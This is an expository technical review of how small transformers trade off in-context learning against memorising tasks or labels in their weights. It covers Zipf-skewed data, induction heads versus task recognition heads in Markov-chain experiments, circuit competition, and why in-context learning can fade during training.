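The balance at exponent 1 is less complete than the two-label test suggests. When Chan and colleagues scored the answers against all possible labels, these models did relatively poorly in context, though still above chance, because they often gave a label that was not in the prompt, even though they were able to copy one that was. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and note that the best exponent may change with the training set-up.

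### How common items slow down copying

Musat and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why skew weakens in-context learning. Their sequences consist of token pairs followed by a single token, and the model must predict that token's partner. A common token usually has the same partner throughout training. A rare token gets a new random vector for every sequence, so the model can't memorise anything about it.

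The network has two attention layers and no feedforward blocks. It can output the usual partner from its weights, or copy the partner from the context with an induction head, a two-layer attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and reads off what followed it. The memorised answer forms first and needs only one change to the weights, while the induction head needs three separate changes.

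Once it has formed, the queries that it answers correctly produce almost no error, and so almost no gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights. Let r be the share of queries that are rare tokens, and v the share of common queries whose partner is not the usual one, as when "Alan" precedes "Baker" instead of "Turing". Memory then fails on a fraction r + (1 − r)v of the data, and Musat and colleagues prove that

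gradient for the induction head ≈ (r + (1 − r)v) × its gradient without the memorised answers

With 10% rare queries and 5% unusual partners, the factor is 0.145, so the induction head gets about a seventh of the gradient. Burstiness increases the gradient. If the relevant pair appears b times among many irrelevant ones, the gradient is b times as large, so three copies would raise it from about a seventh to a little under half.

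The formula gives a rough idea of the Omniglot result. Labels there are fixed, so v = 0. If a model has stored only the ten most common classes, r is the last column of the table. The model can then still learn copying from 71% of the data at exponent 1, but from only 6% at exponent 2 and 0.4% at exponent 3. These shares fit the decline in in-context learning. The comparison is only an analogy, since a model may store more than ten classes and the Omniglot transformer is a much larger network.

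The proof also relies on strong simplifications. It assumes a large vocabulary and that the memorised answers are fully learned, and it fixes some weights that would normally be trained. The result for burstiness also requires irrelevant pairs to greatly outnumber relevant ones, which is not the case when three of eight images are copies. The theory's rare tokens never recur, so it does not cover items that are rare but still frequent enough to memorise.

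### People on the same task

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) reports a version of this experiment with 530 people and small transformers. On each trial, people saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits. One picture in the ring matched the central one, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from it. Nobody told them this rule, but they could discover it from feedback or memorise the digit for each picture.

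The main experiment had 150 training trials and about 30 people for each of four Zipf exponents. At exponent 0, every picture was new. The most common picture appeared 25 times at exponent 1, 92 times at exponent 2, and 139 times at exponent 4. The in-context test used new pictures, and the in-weights test used pictures from training with no match in the ring. Guessing among the ten digits is right 10% of the time.

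After training at exponent 0, people scored 86% on the in-context test and 7% on the in-weights test. After training at exponent 4, they scored 17% on the in-context test and 97% on the in-weights test. The two-layer transformers showed the same reversal, with scores close to 100% on one test and close to chance on the other. The change came near exponent 1 for both people and transformers. A repeat with 120 new participants gave the same results.

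Part of this trade-off comes from the experiment's design. At exponent 0 no picture recurred, so people had nothing to memorise. The in-weights test also sampled pictures at their training frequencies, so the 97% at exponent 4 mostly measures memory for a single picture. The experiment provides little evidence on whether people or transformers store rare items, though both recalled frequent ones better.

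Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield dispute that an exponent of 1 allows both abilities in one model. In their experiment, the two abilities were balanced only on average across networks, because some networks learned to copy and others to recall. The few that beat chance on both tests had memorised some pictures and otherwise picked a digit from the context at random. Larger networks, with up to ten layers, were no different.

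The earlier finding also seems unlikely to be an average over specialists, although Chan and colleagues did average over three runs. One model that only copies and two that only recall would average about 67% on each test, because the two that recall would still score 50% on the in-context test by guessing between its two labels. But Chan and colleagues write that models at exponent 1 perform very well on that test.

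Differences in the training data may also explain the disagreement. In the Omniglot experiment, 10% of sequences were non-bursty, and in almost all of those the model had to recall the label. In the experiment with people, every training trial could be solved by copying, so a network that copied well gained nothing from also storing the answers. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found a distribution that produced both abilities. They drew half the trials from a uniform distribution and half from a Zipf distribution with exponent 2. With this combination, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people did well on both tests. The combined distribution has a few very common pictures, many that appear once, and little in between, much like the mixture of common and rare dice that Yan and colleagues used. At exponent 1, only about 40 of the 150 trials showed a picture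 that never recurred, compared with at least half in many runs of the combined one.

The order of the data affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied trials first did better on the in-context test than people who saw the repetitive ones first, and equally well on recall. With either order, transformers lost their first strategy as they learned the second.

### Rare inputs in a new task

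*In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) analyses how a single attention layer learns linear regression when some inputs are rare. Each input x is one of K perpendicular unit vectors, called features. One feature makes up a constant share of the inputs, and each of the others makes up about 1/K. The coefficients w are new for every prompt, so the network has no stored tasks for the rare features to compete with.

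The features are perpendicular and there is no noise, so an example's output is exactly the right answer for a query with the same feature. The network only has to attend to the matching examples. At the start it attends to all examples equally, so the common feature dominates every prediction.

For a query with a rare feature, training first reduces the attention to the common feature, then increases the attention to the matching examples until they receive nearly all of it. This is slow because the rare feature is the query in only about 1/K of the prompts, and its matching examples at first get only about 1/K of the attention. Each training step therefore changes the relevant attention score by an amount proportional to 1/K². The score has to grow to about log K before the matching examples stand out, which takes on the order of K² log K steps. Doubling the number of rare features roughly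 quadruples the length of this stage. The bound for the common feature doesn't depend on K.

Rare features take longer to learn in this setting, but Huang and colleagues prove that the prediction error becomes equally close to zero for rare and common features. The bound on the training time is of the same order as when all K features are equally common, so a dominant feature adds stages without greatly changing the total training time.

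The proof requires prompts long enough for every rare feature to appear many times, which guarantees the kind of evidence that burstiness provides in the Omniglot experiment. The theorem therefore applies to rare inputs in tasks that are always new and does not cover the case where a whole task is rare.

### From rare classes to rare tasks

A model can recognise a character from the query alone, but it needs rolls to identify a die, even if it has stored the die's bias. Recalling a common character's label from the weights therefore corresponds to retrieving a common die's stored bias. Copying a label from the context corresponds loosely to estimation, although copying one label is much simpler than counting faces or fitting a regression.

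The loss calculation for the dice showed that frequency matters for tasks much as it does for classes. The specific numbers for classes, such as the balance at exponent 1, have no obvious equivalent for tasks.

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) applied a Zipf distribution to the tasks themselves. Each task randomly assigns one of 32 labels to each of 64 item classes. The prompt gives four items with their labels under one task, then a different item to label. The network has to identify the task from the examples and retrieve the new item's label under that task, because it can't copy the answer from the prompt.

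With three equally common tasks, accuracy rose in stages. The network first ignored the examples and was right 30–40% of the time. It then used the labels in the prompt without matching them to their items, which raised accuracy to about 75%. Finally, it used the full item-label pairs and reached 100%.

When the task frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with exponent 1, average accuracy changed little, but the network learned the tasks in different ways. It tended to memorise the most common task first, while for the other two it skipped the stage that ignores context and went straight to the circuit that uses complete pairs. A network that ignores the examples does best by always giving the label from the most common task, so the less common tasks can improve only once it uses the prompt.

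Skewing the items, so that some classes were more common than others, led the network to use the context sooner, whereas skew reduced in-context learning in the Omniglot experiment. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that skew makes the item-label pairs harder to memorise. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the final circuit needs the labels of all three tasks in its weights. A more basic difference from the Omniglot experiment is that each item here has a different label in each task, so the network still needs the prompt even after memorising the common items.

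With three tasks and exponent 1, the shares are about 55%, 27% and 18%, so even the least common task appears often enough to store. The network also can't estimate a task from the prompt, because the labels are random and four labelled items don't reveal the label of a fifth unless the network already knows the task. The experiment shows that a common task can delay the use of context for the others, but not whether a network would store a truly rare task or work it out from the prompt.

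## The circuits that retrieve stored tasks and the circuits that estimate new ones

The evidence on storing and estimating tasks has so far come mainly from what networks predict. Gibson and colleagues also traced the connections behind each behaviour in a small transformer. They found that an induction head estimates new tasks, while a circuit they named the task recognition head retrieves stored ones. The task recognition head can also estimate under some conditions, so its presence alone doesn't show that a network has stored its tasks.

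### Four strategies for one prompt

The training sequences come from K fixed Markov chains over ten states. Gibson and colleagues drew each row of the transition tables uniformly from all possible distributions and used every chain equally often. Their transformer has two layers, one attention head per layer, and a hidden dimension of 64. They trained it on sequences of up to 256 states, with K between 8 and 1,024 in the main runs.

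*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test bed and identified four strategies that a model can use on it. The model can look at how often each state has occurred or at pairs of neighbouring states, and it can use either to retrieve a stored chain or to estimate a new one.

A version with three states, A, B and C, shows how the strategies differ. Suppose a model has stored two chains. The forward chain moves to the next letter 80% of the time (A to B, B to C, C to A), stays put 10% of the time and moves backwards 10% of the time. The backward chain has the same probabilities in the opposite direction. The prompt is A B C A C A B C A, and the model must predict the next state.

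| Strategy | Name in Gibson and colleagues | Evidence used | Prediction for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state estimation | 1-Gen | Frequency of each state | 42%, 25%, 33% |
| Pair estimation | 2-Gen | States that followed earlier A's | 17%, 50%, 33% |
| Single-state retrieval | 1-Mem | Frequency of each state, to identify a stored chain | 10%, 45%, 45% |
| Pair retrieval | 2-Mem | All neighbouring pairs, to identify a stored chain | 10%, 80%, 10% |

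Both kinds of estimation use the counting formula used for the dice. Three earlier A's were followed by B twice and by C once, so pair estimation gives B a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 50%. Single-state estimation ignores that the current state is A.

Retrieval multiplies together the evidence for each stored chain. Seven of the eight pairs in the prompt move forward and one moves backward. Each forward pair multiplies the odds for the forward chain by eight and the backward pair divides them by eight, so the final odds are about 262,000 to 1. Both chains visit each state a third of the time, so single-state retrieval can't separate them and averages their tables.

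The random ten-state chains differ in how often they visit each state, so state frequencies can identify them, but this takes longer than using pairs. With 128 chains, ideal pair retrieval is close to its lowest loss after about 100 states, while ideal single-state retrieval takes about 1,000. Pair estimation matches pair retrieval only after about 10,000 states, far more than the 256 in a training sequence.

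### Identifying the strategy

To find out which strategy a model was using, Gibson and colleagues compared its predictions with those of the four ideal predictors. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and averaged it over sequences from training chains and from newly drawn ones. At almost every combination of K and training time, the model's predictions were close to those of one of the four. The two single-state strategies are harder to tell apart when there are many chains, because both then give nearly equal probabilities to all states, so the model resembles both.

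Park and colleagues had used two tests that were more direct. They shuffled the states in the prompt, which preserves how often each state appears but destroys the information in pairs of adjacent states, so only a model that relies on pairs should change its predictions much. They also gave the model a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains. If the model estimates the new chain from the prompt, its predictions should be no closer to one set than to the other. A weighted mixture of the four strategies reproduced the model's predictions almost exactly, so a network can also be partway between two of them.

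Gibson and colleagues used attention patterns as a separate check. Both pair strategies require the first attention layer to attend to the previous state. The second layer then concentrates on positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state in pair estimation, but spreads its attention over the whole sequence in pair retrieval. These patterns changed at the same values of K and the same points in training as the predictions did.

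### Tracing the connections

Because all blocks share the residual stream, the network can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each block to every later one. Gibson and colleagues split each attention block into queries (used to select which positions to read from), keys (what the queries are matched against) and values (the information read from those positions). The resulting graph has 23 arrows.

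They ran the model on 512 sequences, replaced the vector travelling along one arrow with its average over those sequences (edge ablation), and measured how much the predictions changed. They repeated this for each arrow, then kept the arrows with a large effect and cut all the others at once. They also tried adding and removing single arrows, which led them to change three of the four circuits by one or two arrows. In the final circuits, removing any arrow made the predictions worse, and adding one helped little.

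In the single-state circuits, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, which gives the frequency of each state. For estimation, the first feedforward block turns these frequencies directly into a prediction. For retrieval, the two feedforward blocks combine the frequencies with the current state to produce the matching row of a stored table.

The pair strategies need both attention layers, the first to join each state to its predecessor and the second to gather the pairs from across the sequence. Neither pair strategy appeared when Gibson and colleagues trained a one-layer model. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are enough for Markov chains that depend on any fixed number of earlier states, while a single layer with one head would need an exponentially larger hidden dimension even for an ordinary induction head.

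### The induction head, step by step

In the simplest version of the circuit, the first attention layer looks back one position and copies the previous state into the residual stream. It writes the copy into separate dimensions, so that it doesn't overwrite the state already there. Ten states take up at most ten of the 64 dimensions, which leaves enough room. For the example prompt, each position then holds two states:

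| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | B | C | A | C | A | B | C | A |
| Copied previous state | – | A | B | C | A | C | A | B | C |
| Copy matches the current A | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The second attention layer compares the current state, A, with the copies. It finds matches at positions 2, 5 and 7 and averages the states there, which are B, C and B. The result is two-thirds B and one-third C. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) gives the general formula:

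share of state τ = (times τ has followed the current state) / (earlier occurrences of the current state)

Real attention gives every position some weight. In a simplified network that Gibson and colleagues analysed, each matching position gets a weight of e^β and every other position gets a weight of 1, where training can raise β. If β is zero, the layer averages all nine positions and produces the state frequencies, which are 44% A, 22% B and 33% C. At β = 3, a match counts about 20 times as much as another position, and the output is 6% A, 61% B and 33% C. As β grows further, the output approaches the exact shares.

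A later feedforward block can turn these shares into the log-probabilities the network must output, including the extra count for each state in the ideal formula. In the transformer that Gibson and colleagues traced, the first feedforward block sits between the two attention layers and processes the pairs before the matching step. They suggest that this block may clean up the representation, but note that an induction head can work without it.

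None of these steps requires the weights to contain a transition table, so the circuit works equally well on training chains and new ones. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found such circuits in transformers trained with a newly drawn chain for every sequence, so there was no recurring chain to store.

### The task recognition head, step by step

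The task recognition head begins in the same way, with the first attention layer joining each state to the one before it. The first feedforward block then converts each pair into a vector, its embedding. The second attention layer doesn't search for matches. It averages the embeddings over the sequence, and the average is the task vector. Finally, the second feedforward block combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one. With λ for the embedding, φ for the task vector and ψ for the final decoding, Gibson and colleagues write this as

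φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) and prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

A single number can serve as the task vector when the model only has to tell the forward chain from the backward chain. Let the embedding be +1 for a forward pair, −1 for a backward pair and 0 for a repeated state. The example prompt has seven forward pairs and one backward pair, so the average is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. The positive value indicates the forward chain. The decoder can then look up the row for the current state, A, in the forward table and assign B a probability of 80%.

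Averaging suits retrieval because the log-probability of a sequence under a stored chain is, apart from the starting state's contribution, a sum with one term for each pair. An average of suitable pair embeddings can therefore carry the evidence for every stored chain at once, if the vector has enough dimensions.

The embedding has to be nonlinear, meaning that it can't just add a vector u for the previous state to a vector v for the current state. If it did, the embeddings of the three forward pairs, AB, BC and CA, would sum to u(A) + u(B) + u(C) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C). The embeddings of the backward pairs, BA, CB and AC, would have the same sum, so no choice of u and v could give +1 to every forward pair and −1 to every backward pair.

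Once attention weights are fixed, an attention layer can only add up transformed copies of its inputs. Averaging such a sum over a long sequence leaves only the frequencies of the individual states, so the first feedforward block must register that B came immediately after A. A unit that responds only to the pair AB would do this. Its average would be one-third in a long run of A B C A B C and zero in a long run of A C B A C B, although both sequences contain each state equally often.

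### Tests of the task vector

If the decoder uses the task vector to identify which chain generated the sequence, then replacing that vector should change which chain the model uses to make predictions. To test this, Gibson and colleagues took a model trained on 128 chains, ran it on a sequence from one chain, and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran the model on a sequence from another chain and overwrote that layer's output with the saved vectors.

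The patched model predicted the next state from the current state of the sequence it was reading, but it used the transition table of the chain that supplied the task vector. In the three-state example, this would amount to replacing 0.75 with −0.75 from a backward sequence. The current state would still be A, but the model would predict C. Patching in the opposite direction gave the corresponding result, as did patching the first attention layer for single-state retrieval.

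Gibson and colleagues also estimated how much information the task vector contains about the identity of the chain. Identifying one of K equally likely chains takes log₂ K bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains. The estimate rose towards this limit during training. It is approximate because they calculated it from the embeddings of all possible pairs and treated the resulting task vectors as normally distributed. They left the 64-chain model out of the plot because its estimate fell late in training, which was probably an artefact of the method.

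Neither test shows what information the task vector holds. It might represent the probabilities of the stored chains or a compressed record of the pair frequencies, from which the decoder identifies the chain. To distinguish these, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read either the chain's identity or the pair frequencies from the task vector. For comparison, they did the same with artificial task vectors optimised for the other purpose.

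When the number of chains was small enough for the network's width, the real task vectors revealed the chain's identity better than vectors optimised to hold pair frequencies. They never revealed the pair frequencies better than vectors optimised to identify chains. This supports the view that these models were recognising stored chains. With more chains, the task vectors didn't do better in either comparison, so the evidence is limited to smaller pools.

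Park and colleagues found more direct, though preliminary, evidence of storage. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition tables from neurons in the feedforward blocks when a model was retrieving, but not when it was using pair estimation.

The traced circuit is also less complete than the patching results suggest. Gibson and colleagues derived it from a model with 32 chains. At 64 and 128 chains, patching still worked, but the circuit's connections alone no longer reproduced the model's predictions well, and many more had to be added. They associate the extra connections with pools above their first threshold, K₁*, but they put that threshold at about 94 chains, which doesn't explain why the 64-chain model needed them.

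*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in transformers that memorised particular sequences. Attention heads passed on the identity of the sequence, and feedforward blocks stored its content. Memorising a sequence is closer to memorising a text than to storing a task, so the result supports the general roles of attention and feedforward blocks more than this specific circuit.

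### Estimating with a task vector

Gibson and colleagues then built a network containing only the parts of the task recognition head. It receives the pairs directly, embeds them with one feedforward block, averages the embeddings and decodes the average with a second feedforward block. It has no selective attention, so it can't form an induction head. They varied the number of training chains and the width of the task vector.

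With few chains, this network behaved as expected of retrieval, with a lower loss than ideal pair estimation on training chains but poor performance on new ones. With a very large number of chains and a task vector of about 100 dimensions or more, the circuit that had recognised stored chains estimated unseen ones, and the network's loss on both training and new chains approached that of ideal pair estimation.

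The number 100 is C², where C is the number of states, so there is one dimension for every possible pair. The three-state example has nine pairs. If each has its own dimension, the task vector for the prompt contains 2/8 for AB, 1/8 for AC, 0 for AA and the values for the other six pairs. Since the current state is A, the decoder takes the values for AB, AC and AA and divides them by their total, 3/8. This gives two-thirds for B and one-third for C, the same result as the induction head.

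The minimal network needs both a wide task vector and diverse training to estimate new tasks. When trained on few chains, it retrieved stored tasks even if the vector had room for the whole table of pair frequencies. A narrow vector can't hold all those frequencies, however diverse the training.

The full transformer can also estimate in this way. Gibson and colleagues forced its second attention layer to attend evenly to all positions, which made an induction head impossible. Pair estimation still appeared once the hidden states had about 100 dimensions, and the model again showed all four strategies. The standard model has 64 dimensions, but an induction head needs much less space because it first selects the matching positions and then carries only the ten shares for the current state.

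Estimating a task through a task vector should be much easier when the task has fewer free parameters. Dice need only six face frequencies, which the model can compute by averaging over the prompt. A full set of pair frequencies for an arbitrary Markov chain over 50,000 tokens would take 2.5 billion dimensions.

This makes patching experiments harder to interpret. If a task vector held pair frequencies, overwriting it with one from another sequence would also make the model predict according to that sequence's chain, even if the weights stored no chains. Pair frequencies can also reveal which training chain produced a sequence, so a lot of information about task identity doesn't prove storage either. The model's performance on new chains and what the decoders can read are stronger evidence.

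The same problem arises for language models. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) cites earlier work linking their in-context learning to task vectors, but Gibson and colleagues note that nobody has yet found the circuit that produces these vectors. A task vector in a language model might therefore identify a stored task or summarise one the model has worked out from the prompt.

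## Why one circuit wins during training, and whether it lasts

The small transformer that Gibson and colleagues traced can form either an induction head or a task recognition head, depending on the number of training chains, K, and how long it has trained. It always starts with single-state estimation. With few chains, it then moves to single-state retrieval and gradually to pair retrieval. With more chains, it jumps to pair estimation and begins to retrieve only much later. With even more, it probably keeps estimating however long it trains. Gibson and colleagues put the boundaries between these cases at about 94 chains (K₁*) and about 7,000 (K₂*).

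The benefit of storing the chains barely changes over this range. A sequence of 256 states visits each of the ten states about 25 times. By the same kind of calculation as for the dice, 25 observations carry about 5 nats of information about one row of a transition table, or about 50 nats for all ten rows. Ideal pair estimation has to infer the whole table from the prompt, so its total loss is about 50 nats higher than if it knew the chain. Ideal retrieval only has to identify one chain out of K, which adds ln K nats, or 4.5 for 94 chains and 8.9 for 7,000. Averaged over 256 states, retrieval's loss is lower by about 0.18 nats per state with 94 chains and 0.16 with 7,000. If training always found the lowest loss, it would end in retrieval at both boundaries and well beyond the second.

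### Why the induction head forms on time

As the number of chains, K, grows, each chain supplies less of the training data, so the model memorises the chains more slowly. But every chain helps train the induction head, which forms after about the same number of training steps for any K above K₁*.

The in-context circuit's two halves, copying the previous state and matching the current state against the copies, are useless on their own. A simple calculation suggests that neither half would get any gradient until the other existed. Gibson and colleagues found two weak regularities in the data that start both halves forming. First, a random ten-state chain returns to the state it was in two steps earlier 10.8% of the time on average, slightly more than the 10% expected by chance, which pushes the first layer towards the previous state. Second, states that tend to follow the current state also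 tend to appear where the current state has recently been common, which pushes the second layer towards matching. Once both halves are strong enough to help each other, the loss drops suddenly.

To test this, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a fresh draw, which removes the first regularity. In a simplified network, attention to the previous state then grew with the square of the training time instead of in proportion to it, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts how the waiting time depends on sequence length. That prediction held for networks with a simple position encoding but failed for those with the rotary encoding used in the main model.

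### The race at K₁*

Gibson and colleagues explain the first boundary with a gate between two circuits. Let p_E and p_R be the probabilities that the estimating and retrieving circuits give to the state that actually comes next. The network's prediction for that state is

p = θ p_E + (1 − θ) p_R

where θ is between 0 and 1. Training reduces −log p, and the gradient for θ is proportional to p_E − p_R, so the gate shifts towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The gate also scales the gradients for the circuits themselves, by θ for one and 1 − θ for the other. At θ = 0.9, the estimating circuit's factor is nine times as large. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can decide which one develops, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

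This would produce a sharp boundary, and Gibson and colleagues found one. They counted an induction head as formed if the second layer's matching attention passed a fixed level within 10,000 training steps. At 94 chains, they trained 64 models that differed only in random seed. Nearly every model either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 steps.

Two interventions tested whether speed determines which circuit wins. The first cut the gradient for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its size, without changing the predictions the network makes with any given weights, and used longer training to compensate. K₁* roughly doubled. The second gave the second feedforward block a learned vector for the chain that had generated the sequence, so retrieval no longer had to identify the chain from the prompt. K₁* rose about tenfold. Checks confirmed that the slower gradient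 did not delay single-state retrieval and that the extra vector did not delay the induction head.

The first intervention is the stronger evidence because it changes only the speed of learning. The second also makes retrieval easier and lowers the loss that retrieval can reach, so speed may not explain the whole effect.

### Separate circuits that share one error

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, had already explained a similar boundary by how fast the network learns each method, using a network simple enough to analyse. Their data contains K random vectors, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. A prompt shows 100 labelled vectors and then repeats one of them without its label. The network can copy the label from the prompt or recall it from the weights. It only recalled labels when K was far below 10,000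 and only copied them when K was far above. Near 10,000, each run ended up doing one or the other.

In their theory, the attention layer copies and the feedforward block recalls, and the network adds the two outputs. The circuits share no weights. Copying depends on two numbers: β, which sets how strongly attention favours the matching item, and w, which sets how much the label found there affects the answer. Early in training they follow

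dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c/N) w e^β

Here N is the number of items in the prompt, and c is the average probability that the feedforward block alone gives to the wrong label. This probability starts at one half and falls as the block memorises labels. The factor c₂ also depends on the feedforward block and stays between 0 and 1. As in the theory of Musat and colleagues, memorising leaves less error to drive copying, and if it removes the error soon enough, copying never forms.

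Copying forms if 2c, summed over training, exceeds about N√(2π)e^(−β₀), where N is the prompt length and β₀ is the initial value of β. Nguyen and Reddy measured this sum for the feedforward block alone and found that it grows as K^0.7, where K is the number of items, so ten times as many items give copying about five times as long to form. Copying forms more slowly with a longer prompt, so it needs more items. The theory predicts that the number needed grows as N^1.43, and the measured exponent in the full network was 1.41.

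The feedforward block could memorise up to 50,000 items if it had enough time, so a lack of storage can't explain a boundary near 10,000. Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out a storage limit in other networks.

They also found that copying depends on chance imbalances between the labels in a prompt. When a prompt contains more +1 than −1 labels, the correct answer is slightly more likely to be +1, so attending to labels improves the network's predictions early in training. When they put exactly 50 of each label in every prompt, far fewer runs learned to copy. The imbalance resembles the weak regularities that start the formation of the induction head.

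### The storage limit at K₂*

Above K₁*, the induction head wins the race, but retrieval still offers a lower loss. Gibson and colleagues measured how long it took the model, after the induction head had formed, to get its training loss below that of ideal pair estimation. It can't do this without storing something about the chains. The waiting time rose steeply with K, and they fitted

waiting time ∝ (K₂* − K)^(−2), with K₂* ≈ 7,000

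apart from a linear offset. By this formula, the wait at 6,000 chains is nine times as long as at 4,000, and at 7,000 it becomes infinite.

They also counted the stored chains directly. They treated a chain as stored if the model's loss on it was at least 0.001 nats lower than that of ideal pair estimation. They based this margin on the random variation in models trained on endless new chains. The proportion of stored chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and they extended each curve to estimate its final level. With more than about 256 chains, the model stored only some of them. A straight line through the declining proportions reaches zero at about 5,000 chains, which Gibson and colleagues consider consistent with 7,000.

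Both figures are extrapolations. A finite run can't show that a model will never start to retrieve, and a small change in the shape of the fitted curve could change the estimated limit a lot.

The network's size makes some limit on memorisation plausible. Specifying a ten-state chain takes 90 numbers, so 256 chains take about 23,000 and 7,000 chains take 630,000. The second feedforward block, which turns the task vector into a prediction, has about 33,000 weights. The whole transformer has about 91,000, so it could store 7,000 chains only very roughly.

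To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues used their minimal network, which can't form an induction head. Making the first feedforward block deeper hardly changed the limit. Removing a hidden layer from the second block cut the limit to about a tenth, and widening the task vector raised it considerably. The main difficulty therefore seems to be turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities. But they measured these limits in runs of 400,000 steps, so a network that was merely slow to store its chains would also appear to have a low limit.

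### Why estimation fades

Between the two limits, the model first does well on new chains and later loses this ability while its training loss keeps falling. The first paper devoted to this kind of fading was *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), by Singh, Chan and colleagues. They trained 12-layer transformers on bursty Omniglot sequences. The models learned to copy labels from the prompt, then stopped doing so after much longer training.

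*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this in a network with two attention layers and no feedforward blocks. The network trained on 12,800 character classes, and each prompt contained two labelled characters followed by another drawing of one of them. Copying took over early, coexisted with a second strategy between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then disappeared.

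In the second strategy, the model had memorised which label belongs to which character but, unlike in ordinary in-weights recall, could only use this to choose between labels in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the finished model did barely better than chance. When the correct label was there but attached to the wrong character, the model chose it over the other label in the prompt 98.7% of the time.

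The two strategies share most of their components. In both, the second layer attends to a label and copies it to the output. When the model copies from the prompt, the first layer attaches each character to the label that follows it. As this strategy fades, each position in the first layer stops attending to the previous token and attends to itself instead. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different points in training. Earlier versions of the model, except those from the very start, behaved almost as before when given the second layer from the end of training. When the first layer was kept fixed from some point on, the model's behaviour stopped changing.

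The strategies therefore compete for the first layer but help each other build the second. On data with new random labels in every prompt, where only copying works, the network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of the finished model. That layer might have inherited something from an earlier copying phase, so Singh and colleagues also took second layers from a network trained only on data unsuited to copying. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences enabled copying, while earlier and later ones did not. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, by contrast, the circuits affect each other only through the remaining error.

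Singh and colleagues capture the interaction in a toy model that learns four vectors, a, b, c and d, whose correct values are a*, b*, c* and d*:

loss = (‖a*⊗b*⊗c* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d*⊗b*⊗c* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only if all three of its vectors are right. Both strategies need b and c, which represent the second layer. Copying also needs a, while the other strategy needs d. The last term represents competition for the first layer by penalising having both a and d. The vector a forms first because it has 20 entries and d has 160. If μ is zero, copying stays, but if μ is positive, copying can't bring the loss to zero, so d eventually replaces a.

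This suggested that copying would last if it were as accurate as the competing strategy. Copying has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the competing strategy links each character to one fixed label. Singh and colleagues therefore put the exact query drawing in the prompt. Copying then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer model, although the comparison run with different drawings had not completely stopped copying in that model either.

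The same explanation works for the Markov chains, where retrieval is better by about 0.16 to 0.18 nats per state. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, both strategies can give perfect answers, but weight decay favours recall. Once the feedforward block has memorised most labels, little error remains to maintain the copying circuit, so weight decay shrinks it. Copying faded when they applied stronger weight decay to the attention layer than to the feedforward block. In their theory, copying lasts if the weight w has no decay.

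### How samples of a rare class add up

The 2024 theory of in-context and in-weight learning by Chan and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the Omniglot experiments, connects fading directly to rarity. It compares the errors of a predictor that uses the weights and one that uses the prompt, separately for each input. After n samples of an input with C possible labels, the in-weight predictor's loss exceeds the best possible by about

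(C − 1)/2 × (ln n)/n

The in-context predictor averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to those whose inputs are similar to the query. Its attention can't become infinitely sharp, so irrelevant examples cause some error that more training doesn't remove. An ideal gate would use the prompt while n is small and switch to the weights once they give a lower error.

In one illustration, there are ten possible labels and eight examples in the prompt. If only one example is relevant, the in-context predictor's loss can't fall below about 0.49 nats, and the formula predicts that the in-weight predictor will match it after roughly 30 samples. With three relevant examples, the lower limit is about 0.19 nats, and the in-weight predictor needs a little over 100 samples to match it. The exact numbers mean little because the illustration assumes quite weak attention. But the comparison still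 shows that the switch depends on how often the model has seen that particular input, and that clearer evidence in the prompt delays it.

A rare class therefore favours using the prompt at first, but after enough training the model can recall it. Chan and colleagues report that transformers trained on mixtures of common and rare data behaved as the theory predicts. They note that the theory can't explain why in-context learning fades when both predictors could become equally accurate, and they found cases where it persisted or coexisted with memorisation. The experiment with identical drawings fits this, since it removed the remaining disadvantage of copying.

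### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, describes the same changes without referring to circuits. It treats the network as a weighted average of ideal retrieval and ideal estimation. After t training steps, the share of retrieval in the average is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

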